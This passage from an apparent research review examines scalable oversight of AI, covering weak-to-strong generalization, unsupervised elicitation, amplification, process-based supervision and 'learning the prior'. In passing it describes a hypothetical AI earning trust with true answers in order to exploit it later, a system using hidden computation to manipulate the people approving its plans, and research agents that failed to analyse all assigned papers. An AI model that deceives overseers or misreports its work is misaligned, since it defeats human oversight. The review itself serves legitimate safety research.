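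Burns and colleagues also warned that pretraining leakage might make their results too optimistic. The large models had probably seen questions like the test questions during pretraining, while the most advanced abilities of future models may never appear in their training text and so may be harder to elicit. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants abilities beyond those people have shown, but much less so for the argument about tacit knowledge, which relies on human skill having leaked into the weights through human text. As a partial check, they ran a test where such leakage was impossible, using an older image classifier to teach a model that had learned from images without labels. The student still recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap.

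They also warn, more importantly for amplification, that future models may predict what people will say so well that they reproduce the teacher's errors. In distillation, a student that imitated the amplified overseer perfectly would score well without using its own better judgment.

A student can also improve on its teacher by averaging out the teacher's random mistakes, so the 2023 results alone don't prove that the improvement comes from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining. They trained each version on a smaller model's labels of which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. Early versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their teachers. Later versions improved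 and then levelled off. A version's performance correlated closely with how easily a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from its internal activity, with an R² of about 0.90 in one setting.

This is good evidence that, in language models, the improvement depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Yao and colleagues call pretraining fundamentally necessary. That is too strong as a general claim, since they acknowledge that other theoretical work gets the effect without pretraining under particular assumptions. Their proof also replaces pretraining with principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical procedure. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for small two-layer networks that a weak teacher can elicit one piece of a student's pretrained knowledge while the student keeps its general abilities.

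### Labels from the model itself

If the student already has the skill, the teacher's labels may not be needed at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data, with no correct answers and no human labels. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, released the work in June 2025 and revised it in January 2026. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it tries to maximise

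U(D) = α · Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

The sum is high if the pretrained model, with weights θ, can predict each label from the others. The constant α sets how much the sum counts relative to contradictions. People define contradictions with a simple rule. For example, replies A and B can't each be better than the other.

Suppose the data contain four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests, and the reverse of each. The rule requires each claim and its reverse to have opposite labels, which leaves four possible labellings. The one that favours honesty and correct code is the most predictable to the pretrained model, because both preferences fit its concept of harmlessness. Without the rule, the search can end up giving every example the same label, which is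 perfectly predictable but useless.

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

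Wen and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks with Meta's Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two. They also tried a task people are bad at, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Source of the comparison labels | Accuracy after training on the comparison labels | Accuracy after training on ICM labels |
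|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a maths problem correct? | Answer key | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is this claim true? | Answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | One person's choice for each pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Blog posts: which one did a man write? | What the authors said about themselves | 80.5% | 79.7% |

Before any of this training, the models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. Nobody taught them the answers, so the ability must largely have been in the weights already. Wen and colleagues can't rule out that Llama's pretraining data included the benchmarks, but the low starting scores make memorised answers an unlikely explanation. On Alpaca, the model's own labels were more useful than crowdsourced human ones, but the test measured agreement with the majority of four people, so it shows only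 that ICM's labels beat one person's noisy opinion.

The blog posts are the closest match to tacit knowledge. The five people the researchers recruited were right about 60% of the time, and the model about 80%. The model had learned from ordinary text to tell the authors apart, and its score doesn't show which features of the writing it used.

In the revised version, Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons with Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant to get high scores. The assistant did as well on average as one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's professional-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. In direct tests of reward models trained on 5,000 labels each, however, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels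 did better on average than the one trained on the model's own labels. It also reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the others were close to guessing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why labels that are merely consistent with each other tend to be right. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, an initial estimate of which answers are likely, and argues that no other prior available in practice comes as close to the process that generates the data. This is plausible where people mostly write what is true, but less reassuring for questions that most writers get wrong.

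### When the wrong concept comes out

ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the pretrained model in a given task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. When they asked the model which of two poems was better, its answers matched this preference no more often than chance, because mentioning the sun has no bearing on how it judges poems. Personal or local standards, such as what one particular neighbour takes as a snub, would be equally hard to elicit. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the June 2025 version, adds that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles, because the algorithm gives them only limited control over how the model behaves.

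A model can also have learned a concept in pretraining, yet elicitation picks up a more prominent one instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B political statements from a fact-checking website and tried several ways of eliciting whether each was true. With almost every method, the answers matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even though the prompt asked about the facts. In another test, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, and accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points with most methods.

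Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so these results don't directly overturn those of Wen and colleagues. But they included a method related to ICM that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They point out that this kind of failure could go unnoticed in real use, because nobody would have the correct answers to compare with.

### Trusting an intuition on its record

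An overseer with no correct answers could still look at how often the model has been right. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) raised a version of this problem using Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician known for sudden insights he could not explain. Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. Zhu thinks explicit, step-by-step reasoning can verify such results, but he sees no reason why it should be able to produce them. To properly oversee an AI theorem-prover that reasons like Ramanujan, HCH would need to know everything the prover knows, and Zhu therefore doubts that it could.

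Dai guessed that HCH would have to work out how the prover functions and then reason the same way. That could take far more work than running the prover, because it might require new mathematical theory. Christiano, by contrast, thought an overseer may use an intuition simply because it works. During amplification, H can ask a copy how often the model has been right about claims of this kind and give that record as a reason to believe the next one.

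The difficulty is how far the record extends. Let A be the hypothesis that the model is always right, and C the hypothesis that it is right only where people can check. A hundred correct answers in a row are strong evidence against a model that is right nine times in ten, which would manage such a run about once in 38,000 attempts. But A and C both predict a perfect record, so the evidence doesn't favour either:

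p(A | record) / p(C | record) = p(A) / p(C).

The overseer's relative confidence in A and C doesn't change however long the record gets, so Christiano's argument works only if A was more likely than C to begin with. A was clearly more likely for Ramanujan, because he couldn't have known which of his formulas other people would prove decades later, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if he had been right about only those.

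For an AI system, C may be quite likely. Christiano's example is a system that gives true answers to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. A pretrained model could fit C without any such plan, because it learned to predict what people write. In arithmetic or everyday translation, other people and the world correct writers' mistakes, so predicting what they write mostly gives the right answer. Where nothing corrects those mistakes, the model may just repeat a common belief. Cunningham expects a language model to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. Its accurate answers about water are therefore no reason to believe its answers about astrology.

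The model's confidence doesn't reliably show where its knowledge from pretraining ends. Canavan and colleagues tested their elicitation methods on Llama 3.1 70B, using a mix of solutions to maths problems and political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. But with every method that used no correct labels for these tasks, the model was about as confident in the political claims as in the maths.

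Slow feedback is a smaller problem, because the results of a transit plan will eventually add to the record, even if they take ten years. The argument fails for claims that nobody can ever check, such as what a dead author meant by an ambiguous line, or whether a user would have wanted something different if they had thought longer. An overseer who accepts these claims is relying on a prior belief about what kind of process the model is, and more correct answers elsewhere won't test that belief.

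### Doing the task and explaining it

The objection from tacit knowledge has two parts. The first is that an amplified system can't do the task, because splitting it up destroys the skill. Pretraining is a good answer to this for skills that people show in their writing, provided someone can get the model to apply the right concept. The second is that nobody can explain how the system did the task. Pretraining doesn't solve this, because a copied skill is no easier to explain than the original, and ICM produces labels without reasons.

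Pretraining likewise addresses only part of Dai's worry about learning from mistakes. Developers can fine-tune a pretrained translator on a customer's correction, and it may well do better next time. But they still won't know which judgment was wrong, or what else the fine-tuning changed.

Suppose an overseer comparing pairs of blog posts is right 60% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44% of pairs, and the model will be right in about 73% of those disagreements. An overseer who always defers to the model will therefore do better than one who always overrules it, but will still accept a mistake in more than a quarter of the disagreements. To improve on this, the overseer would need to know why the model chose as it did.

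## The case that pretraining brings in knowledge nobody has checked

Relying on a skill that nobody can explain, even if it is useful, undercuts one reason for splitting tasks up, which was to let people see how a system reaches its answers. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at Ought, argued for visible steps in 2022. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based, where developers adjust all the parts together until the final results score well, to process-based, where people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning at each step. The process-based approach is now called process-based supervision.

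People already trust a good deal of work on this basis. Engineers could expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one before, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. Like Christiano, Ought worries about results that arrive too late to train on and measures that a system can game. It therefore wants each part of a system to have a role that people understand and an argument that it will fill that role, with as little work as possible happening inside networks that nobody can read. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect the most dangerous hidden failures in models that can conceal extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that their overseers couldn't follow.

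Labelling the parts of a model by function is not enough to let people inspect what those parts have learned. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how a move will change it, and one that estimates who is winning and what to play next. Training adjusts the three networks together, so the one that predicts changes need not describe the game in terms a person would recognise.

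Ought concedes that every neural network is outcome-based inside, because training sets each layer to whatever makes the whole network perform well. A process-based system that uses neural networks is therefore outcome-based below a certain level, and it matters how much of the work happens below that level. Ought's example of a process-based question-answerer has separate networks for writing search queries, extracting passages and summarising them, each trained on human demonstrations of its one job. A general language model would bring everything it learned from predicting text to all three jobs. One reader of the 2022 article asked whether fine-tuned models have the safety profile of process-based or outcome-based systems. Fine-tuning gives a model a role but doesn't remove what it learned in pretraining.

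### Keeping track of unexplained computation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London start-up Conjecture, turns a similar worry into a design rule. Conjecture calls any computation that works although nobody understands how "Magic". It accepts that useful systems will need some Magic, and asks builders to use as little as they can and to record where and why they use it. The goal is a system that solves problems by the same reasoning a person would use.

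Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers who switch off that protection have to mark the code "unsafe", so anyone looking for such errors knows where to start. In an amplified system, a similar mark would go on every call to the pretrained model. The marks would help if those calls were rare, but if the same model answers every subquestion, every answer is marked and a reader can't use the marks to decide which ones to doubt.

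This is why Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) recommends using language models sparingly and training them for specific, predictable tasks. Conjecture chose not to publish technical details. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* points out that the company had said little about how to build such a system, beyond dividing it into smaller modules whose communication people can inspect. The proposal therefore shows what its supporters want, but gives less evidence that it is feasible.

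Conjecture's founders, Leahy and Alfour (2024), later objected directly in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* that people who build on pretrained models can't know everything that is already in them, and that reverse engineering seems hopeless. Their example is a social network's recommendation algorithm. If a programmer added a line of code that made members of an ethnic minority 10% less popular, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it, but a trained neural network could have the same effect without containing any such line.

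### Examined questions, unexamined answers

The argument against relying on a pretrained model inside a decomposition can be set out in four steps:

1. People have reason to trust a decomposition because they can examine its steps, meaning the subquestions and the way the answers combine.
2. When a pretrained model answers a subquestion, its answer depends on billions of weights, and nobody has examined what they hold.
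3. Examining a subquestion doesn't reveal what the answer to it depends on.
4. A system can therefore ask only questions that people have examined and still give answers that rest on unaudited knowledge.

One of Ought's own examples shows how this could happen. A system tries to find out whether iron supplements would help someone. It searches for studies, asks several questions about each, discards any study that fails one, and summarises the rest. One question is whether the people in the study were similar to the person asking.

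Suppose a tired woman of 30 asks, and the search finds 30 trials. Twenty tested young men and found no benefit, while ten tested women her age and found a benefit. Sex matters because women of that age lose iron through menstruation. But medical writing has often treated men as the standard case, and a model that has absorbed this habit may count all 30 groups as similar to her because they were all healthy adults of about 30. Its summary would then be that two thirds of the relevant trials found no benefit. If the model had treated sex as relevant, it would have kept only the ten trials in women, all of which found a benefit.

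The question was sensible, and a reviewer who opens one of the 20 trials can confirm that the participants were healthy adults of the right age. The error came from the model's sense of which similarities matter, which is not in the list of steps. Asking the model to explain itself may reveal this, but a good explanation is not guaranteed. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models to produce both correct answers and sound reasoning as an open challenge.

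The argument is much weaker when people can check an answer without knowing where it came from. Anyone can look up whether a trial had a placebo group, but checking many such answers is a lot of work. Five questions about each of 10,000 papers produce 50,000 answers, and at 30 seconds each, one person would need about ten working weeks to check them. Checking a sample takes less time, but if a bias affects 1% of the answers, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it completely. And a reviewer who also thinks of men as the standard case will approve the wrong answers no matter how many they read. So the argument applies best to judgments of similarity, plausibility or tone, which are also the judgments that a pretrained model was supposed to supply where decomposition could not.

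### Human brains are unexamined too

Nobody has checked what a human overseer knows either. A doctor could make the same mistake about the iron trials, and the model would have learned it from people. Conjecture grants that much of human intuition counts as Magic. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stuhlmüller similarly concedes that people aren't very good at introspecting on their own thoughts.

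Conjecture answers that people are far more familiar with human thinking. They know from long experience when it works tolerably well, and their laws and institutions are built around human limits. An exact simulation of someone's brain would be as opaque as the original, but people might trust it because they trust the copying process to preserve the person. Conjecture instead wants systems that people can trust because they understand them. A pretrained model offers neither ground for trust, since pretraining doesn't copy any particular person and nobody can understand the resulting model by inspecting it.

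This comparison still removes one version of the objection. Amplification never relied entirely on examined steps, even with a human at the bottom of the tree, since Christiano allowed that its core might be messy reasoning learned from people. Copies of H would also repeat H's mistakes, just as a model repeats its own at every call, so the objection can't rest on contrasting the model with a panel of people who would disagree.

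Two differences remain. A pretrained model has absorbed material from many fields that H doesn't know, so H is less likely to recognise its errors. It may also fail in ways that experience with people doesn't prepare anyone for. Stuhlmüller describes a model that puts the chance of a clinical trial failing at 30%, then changes its estimate when the user mentions the average failure rate or the lack of research on the molecule. An expert would already have considered most such points. Stuhlmüller says it is hard to predict what will change a model's answer. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but he works with these models daily and has tried to fix the problem.

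Pretrained models might still fail in familiar ways. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, mostly accepts that a system which learned almost entirely by imitating human text would make only the kinds of plans that people typically make, which would make pretraining a source of safety. But he doubts that such training could produce the most powerful systems, and developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Elicit's *Against RL*, published in January 2025 by the company that grew out of Ought, warns that this pushes models away from transparent reasoning. The more of a model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, the less people can assume that it will fail as a human would.

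### Testing the model through a small set of inputs

Even if nobody can read the weights, people could restrict what the model sees and record everything it answers. Saunders's argument that a lookup table could replace a limited overseer applies to a model as much as to a person. A model's answers are easier to tabulate than a person's, because the model doesn't get tired and developers can fix its settings so that it gives the same answer to the same input every time.

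Once a table replaces the model, anything in the weights that doesn't appear in an entry can no longer affect the answers. The table is a good reply to the claim that pretrained knowledge is uncheckable in principle, because it replaces an unknown amount of knowledge with a finite list that people can read.

Someone still has to judge the list. Testers can look for plainly harmful entries, but an entry that treats two groups of healthy adults as similar would look fine. The table also protects only the part of the system it replaces. If the student in the distillation step starts from pretrained weights and reads whole questions, it can use knowledge the table was meant to keep out. To get the full benefit, developers would have to restrict the student too, or start it from random weights and lose the advantages of pretraining.

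Practical systems drop the restriction instead. A model that judges whether a trial's participants resemble the person asking needs at least the abstract as input. At the rate Saunders used, a 300-word abstract has more than 10²⁰⁰ plausible versions, which is too many to tabulate. In the 2026 interview, Stuhlmüller describes a search about a friend's cancer that still left around 5,000 papers after filtering. People can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs such a model might see.

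Elicit, which Stuhlmüller and Byun now run, still says that it prefers transparent systems made of bounded components to large black-box models. Its checks mostly concern which steps the system carries out. Stuhlmüller describes an informal test in which his team told several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicology of a type of cancer drug. When asked afterwards, models answered that they hadn't analysed all 100. To address this kind of failure, Elicit uses a small programming language in which an agent writes which operations to perform on which papers. Ordinary software then makes sure that they all happen.

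This guarantees that the system applied the question to every paper, but not that its answers were good. Byun stresses that document 5 and document 9,999 go through the same process, which also means that a bias in the model can affect both. The record of tool calls, which shows when a model opened a file or ran a search, is more informative. If a model describes a trial's methods without opening the methods section, the description must have come from somewhere else, possibly its weights. In the iron example, though, the model reads the right passage but applies the wrong idea of similarity, so the record would look normal.

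Testing how sensitive a conclusion is to changes in the input, as Byun suggests, would do better there. A tester could change "healthy men" to "healthy women" in an abstract and see whether the model's verdict on similarity changes. If it doesn't, the tester can see the bias without reading the weights. But the tester has to think of varying sex, and someone who shares the bias may not. Stuhlmüller would like answers to come with evidence of this sort, which he calls certificates of reasoning. He thinks they are well developed in mathematics, where a formal proof can serve as one, but not in less exact fields.

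### Byrnes on what the supervisor sees

Byrnes at first found the idea of process-based supervision misleading. Suppose an AI system is designing a cheaper sensor for cars and prints each proposed step for people to approve. The steps may look like an engineer's plan, but the system produces each one through computation that people can't see. Printing the steps doesn't ensure that the system is doing nothing else. A capable system might use the hidden computation to work out how to manipulate the people who read the plan. This resembles the argument about the iron trials, except that Byrnes is worried about hidden aims as well as hidden knowledge.

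Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker, had written in favour of process-based supervision. After a long exchange with him, Byrnes concluded that Karnofsky meant training a system on people's judgments of its proposals, rather than limiting its hidden computation. For example, the system may think unobserved for five hours and then propose to send an email. People judge the proposal before anyone sends the email, and training uses only that judgment, never the email's consequences. Training therefore never rewards the system for gaining money or influence in the real world, and Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem it addresses. But the approach, which researchers now also call MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), doesn't limit how much unaudited knowledge goes into a proposal, so it doesn't answer the objection to pretrained models.

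Byrnes thinks Ought's version probably does restrict the hidden part, but he objects that such a system may not be much use. If each hidden stretch involves only a little computation, he no longer worries that the system will plot against its overseers, but he also doubts that it can work out anything difficult.

Byrnes expects step-by-step approval to have serious drawbacks even when it works as intended. A system designing an aeroplane might propose to ask the bolt supplier at what temperature its factory tempers steel. This could be an excellent question, but the person approving it would have to distinguish it from a thousand or a million similar questions, most of which would get the project nowhere. They would need nearly as much context as the system has built up by working on the design, and a careful audit could mean redoing much of the project. Byrnes also mentions move 37, a famous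 move by the Go program AlphaGo that went against what experts teach. A supervisor who approved only steps whose reasons they understood would have rejected it.

This is close to Dai's objection to decomposition. The system has tacit knowledge of the problem that a short explanation can't convey, so the supervisor either rejects good steps or approves steps without understanding them. Pretraining makes supervision harder because the model acquired much of this knowledge before the project began, so no project record will contain it.

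Byrnes accepts that thorough audits, with help from other AI systems, would reduce the disadvantage, but he doesn't think they would remove it. He also accepts Karnofsky's point that a habit of proposing steps that look better than they are is unlikely to lead to an AI system escaping human control. That is reassuring about catastrophe, but much less so about the iron trials, where the harm is a wrong answer that looks right. Ought also replies that questions such as the effects of a policy over thirty years provide hardly any outcomes to train on, so a competitor who ignores the process gains little. But where outcomes are plentiful, Ought expects strong pressure to tune every part for the overall result, until the parts no longer have separate meanings.

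### Starting with less knowledge

Leahy and Alfour propose changing pretraining itself. They imagine an "empty" language model that first learns patterns but no facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, check how the model generalised from each, and undo any addition that had unwanted effects. This would give them a record of the information that had gone into the model. They would also have a record of what the model had inferred from that information, which Leahy and Alfour call "cognitive provenance".

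They describe the idea as speculative and too expensive for them to pursue, so they instead fine-tune models that others have pretrained. The idea might not solve the problem in the iron example either. Treating men as the standard case is more a pattern in how people write than a fact that someone could leave out, so a model could pick it up before developers had added any facts about medicine.

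Leahy and Alfour list tasks that depend on style or "vibes" as a reason to train a model at all, since these would be too painful to write and maintain as code. But they object to skill entering the system when nobody can tell what else came with it. *Against RL* adds that this knowledge is difficult to correct afterwards. In pretraining, as in later training, each example changes the weights by a fixed rule, with no step that checks whether the change is justified. Knowledge stored as opaque matrices is also hard for a model to revise deliberately. By 2026, Stuhlmüller was working on ways for a system to keep more of what it learns outside the weights, in a form people can read.

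## The proposal to write the learned knowledge down and judge it

Christiano had already proposed in *Learning the prior* (July 2020) that a system should learn everything it can from its data, but store that knowledge in a form that people can read and judge. An amplified overseer could then use skills that decomposition loses, without accepting whatever else a network had picked up along with them. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, described a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021).

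### Rules that no person would endorse

In Barnes's example, some people want to sort photos of dogs by breed but don't know the breeds and have no guide to them. They have a large set of labelled photos, D, and a set without labels, D*. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some in D* are on grass. Two rules for identifying a husky fit D equally well: the dog is large, fluffy and looks like a wolf, or the lower half of the photo has a lot of white in it. A person would immediately choose the first rule, but a network may well learn the second and then mislabel the huskies on grass.

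A learner's prior is what it considers likely before it sees the data. People have beliefs about how objects and categories work, but a network's prior is implicit in its design and training, which favour whichever rule is easiest to learn. Christiano regards this as a safety problem because the prior determines how a network answers questions when nobody can check the answers. Barnes describes a more worrying version of the husky problem. People can train a model only on questions they can answer themselves, so a model that answers truthfully and one that answers as a person would can do equally well in training. On harder questions, the second model would not report what it has learned.

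Pretraining changes the prior, since a model trained on text about dogs probably expects a breed name to describe the dog. *LaMPP* (2023) uses such expectations directly. A language model estimates which labels are likely before the image is considered, such as which objects belong in the same kind of room, and a separate model relates the labels to the image. But a prior learned from human text is not the prior people would endorse. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, for instance, Llama models often confused truth with political leaning.

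### Replacing the data with a text

If both sets of photos are small, a person can study D, learn the breeds and label D*. If D* is large, people can label a random sample of it, and a network can learn to predict their labels for the rest. Because the sample is random, the network never has to extend a rule to a new kind of photo. People make all the decisions about how to apply what they learned from D to D*.

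This stops working when D holds billions of examples, because nobody can study them all. Christiano's solution is to search for a background text, z, that contains the lessons of D:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are. A model learns to predict these judgments, which gives Prior(z).
2. People read a candidate text, take it as true, and say how likely each label y is for a photo x from D. A model f learns to predict their answers, so f(y | x, z) is the probability that someone who had read z would give to label y.
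3. A search looks for the text z* that maximises log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y | x, z), where the sum covers every labelled photo in D. Researchers keep retraining both models on the texts that the search has reached.
4. People read z* and label a random sample of D*. A model learns from their labels and labels the rest.

Few people can put a probability on a page of text, so Barnes suggests asking which of two texts is more plausible. The text can also express uncertainty, as in Christiano's example that each infected person passes a disease on to between two and three others.

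Training rewards f for predicting the reader, never for labelling D correctly. If f could recognise a husky but the reader couldn't, f would gain nothing by using that ability. f can raise the second term only by putting something in z that people can use to make predictions. This differs from training a network to give a prediction and an explanation together, where the explanation need not have anything to do with how the network made the prediction.

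Starting f from a pretrained model puts some of this at risk. The model already encodes what huskies look like, so f may predict readers' answers as if they had that knowledge too. A text that says almost nothing about huskies would then appear to fit the data well, and the knowledge would still be in the weights. Collecting more answers from real readers should correct this, but only for the kinds of text and photo that the answers cover.

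Labelling a random sample doesn't rule out rare failures either. Suppose a model learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, and gives a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no disastrous answers over N questions, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one over the next 10N. When a reader raised this, Christiano agreed, and replied that the method is meant to get the right behaviour on average and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

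### A sensible text against an odd one

Barnes's two rules fit the labelled photos equally well, so the more plausible one is chosen however many photos there are. The choice is harder if the less plausible rule fits slightly better. This could easily happen with huskies, because a novice will have no trouble seeing snow but will hesitate over whether the animal in some photos looks like a wolf.

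Suppose people consider the sensible text 10,000 times as plausible as the odd one. On a typical photo from D, a reader of the sensible text gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, and a reader of the odd text gives it 0.95. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | Sensible text: a husky looks like a wolf | Odd text: a husky is a photo with white at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Prior(z) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
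| log Prior(z) | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Fit to 100 photos | −10.5 | −5.1 |
| Total for 100 photos | −15.1 | −18.9 |
| Fit to 200 photos | −21.1 | −10.3 |
| Total for 200 photos | −25.7 | −24.1 |

The sensible text scores better with 100 photos but worse with 200. The odd text starts 9.2 behind and gains about 0.054 per photo, so it catches up at the 171st.

This reversal is desirable when the odd text is true. Many scientific discoveries seemed implausible at first, and a method that never let evidence outweigh people's expectations could not learn anything surprising. The reversal is harmful in the husky case, where more photos of the same kind only strengthen the wrong rule because none of them shows a husky on grass. The prior counts once while the fit counts for every example, so with a billion examples people's judgment would decide only between texts whose fit is almost identical.

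A better search might find a third text that describes the dog and adds that people usually photograph huskies on snow. Readers would find it plausible and could use the snow as a clue without treating it as the definition of a husky. The method therefore depends on whether the search finds such texts and whether words can describe the dog well enough to compete with the shortcut.

### When nobody can read the whole text

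If z were only a few pages of notes, the system could do only what a person can do with them. Christiano points out that this person may do worse than someone who has spent years practising on D, and he wants the system to do at least as well as a network trained directly on the data. He therefore lets z grow to the size of a library and uses amplification to consult it. A person with a question about x asks copies of the system to find the relevant parts of z, then combines what they report. Debate could be used instead, with two models arguing about what to predict if everything in z were true and quoting short passages to a human judge.

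For translation, z might contain grammar, idioms and notes on usage. Even Christiano's "impoverished overseer" could look these up a little at a time, so it would have somewhere to keep what the system learns about French.

A library may be too long to write out, so another model could produce any part of it on request. Christiano preferred to arrange z as a tree, in which each complicated object refers to slightly simpler ones, down to objects that a person can read directly. To make the search manageable, he would also have it choose a compact code, which the model expands into readable statements. No person could read the code itself, so people would depend on the model to expand it correctly.

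Christiano was excited about the proposal because he thought it might remove one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles to amplification, namely that a model may contain knowledge that nobody can extract from it. He also thought it very possible that the approach could not work, for fundamental philosophical reasons.

### Judging a thousand statements at once

Once z is as large as a library, people also have to judge its plausibility without reading it. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed this problem in notes from January 2021, published with comments from two other researchers as *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022).

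Irving imagines a z that contains four versions of the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. If each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is also about 90%, because they mean nearly the same thing. Adding "Tomatoes are usually red", also at 90%, lowers the chance that all five are true to about 81%. The difference grows with the length of the text. A thousand statements that are each 99% likely have a 99% chance of all being true if they repeat one another, but about one chance in 23,000 if they are independent. Sorting the statements into groups doesn't solve this, because a model could generate a long series that shifts gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with no clear place to divide it.

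Irving hoped that people could judge small sets of statements and that some procedure could work out the probability of the whole from these judgments. No procedure can do this in general. For example, suppose a fair four-sided die is rolled and the three statements are that the result is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 2 or 3. Each is true half the time, and any two are true together a quarter of the time, but all three are never true at once. If the last statement is instead that the result is 1 or 4, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three are true together a quarter of the time. Someone who judged only single statements and pairs couldn't tell these cases apart.

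Rohin Shah thought ordinary debate might be enough to judge the probability of the text z. One debater says the probability is 10⁻³⁰ and the other says 10⁻²⁴. They split the text in half, pick the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they reach one sentence. Irving replied that the probability of that sentence still depends on everything else in z. He didn't know how to structure a debate about it that people could judge, and he took this as some evidence that no such debate exists. Comparing texts in pairs, as Barnes suggests, avoids absolute probabilities, but the effect of adding one sentence still depends on the rest of the text.

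Irving also saw a benefit in judging z as a whole. His example comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to demand, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A system asked about the two policies in separate conversations could recommend both without anyone noticing the conflict. A good way of judging z would look for such conflicts across all the questions people might ask. Factored decomposition has the same weakness because each copy answers without seeing the others' work. A shared z that people had checked for consistency would help.

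People also judge plausibility poorly, even for short statements. A defender of the method can reply that no better standard is available, and that people who trust a network's prior more than their own can adopt it. This reply is fair, but it doesn't help with errors that the judges share, such as treating men as the standard case in the iron example. The search might not even include such an assumption in the text, because stating that results from men apply to women wouldn't improve the predictions of readers who already assume it.

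### Why the text may end up resembling the weights

About a year after the original post, a commenter asked Christiano whether the method assumes that z can be a much smaller core of insights than D, as the laws of physics are for a table of planetary movements. Christiano answered that a network's weights are already a condensed version of D and z only has to compete with the weights, so he expected z to be roughly as large as they are. He then raised his most serious doubt, which was that if people need z to predict as well as the network does, z may have to look quite a lot like the weights themselves. He wondered whether the proposal was in some sense only a restatement of the original problem, and the commenter agreed.

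Size alone makes the proposal look difficult. The smaller Llama model that Wen and colleagues used has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. About 27,000 books of 100,000 words would fill the same space, and reading them full-time at 250 words a minute would take nearly 90 years. Much of this may be redundant, and z only has to include the part relevant to the task, but a text a hundredth as long would still take most of a year to read.

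The argument is weaker for knowledge that can be stated briefly. A network trained on planetary movements might need millions of weights to approximate what Newton's laws express in a few lines. For such subjects, a short z could match or beat the network. The argument is strongest for subjects like the look of a breed or the tone of a letter, where nobody has found a short description and there may not be one.

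In his 2020 proposal, Christiano imagined a z much bigger than any network and produced by another model. He later moved away from that idea and came to think z would have to reflect the structure of the network that people were trying to replace. Irving similarly said a likely endpoint was that z is just the weights, with statements produced only when someone asks for them.

Barnes describes a version that accepts this from the start. Here z can be a neural network together with notes on what its parts do. For example, one note might say that neuron 327 indicates dog ears, and another that the final neuron indicates a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and people judge whether they are consistent. If the part labelled "husky" becomes active whenever the part labelled "snow" does, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, people can reject the combination as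 implausible. But they would need to see that the notes are accurate, which depends on whether anyone can read knowledge directly from the weights.

### Whether tacit knowledge survives as text

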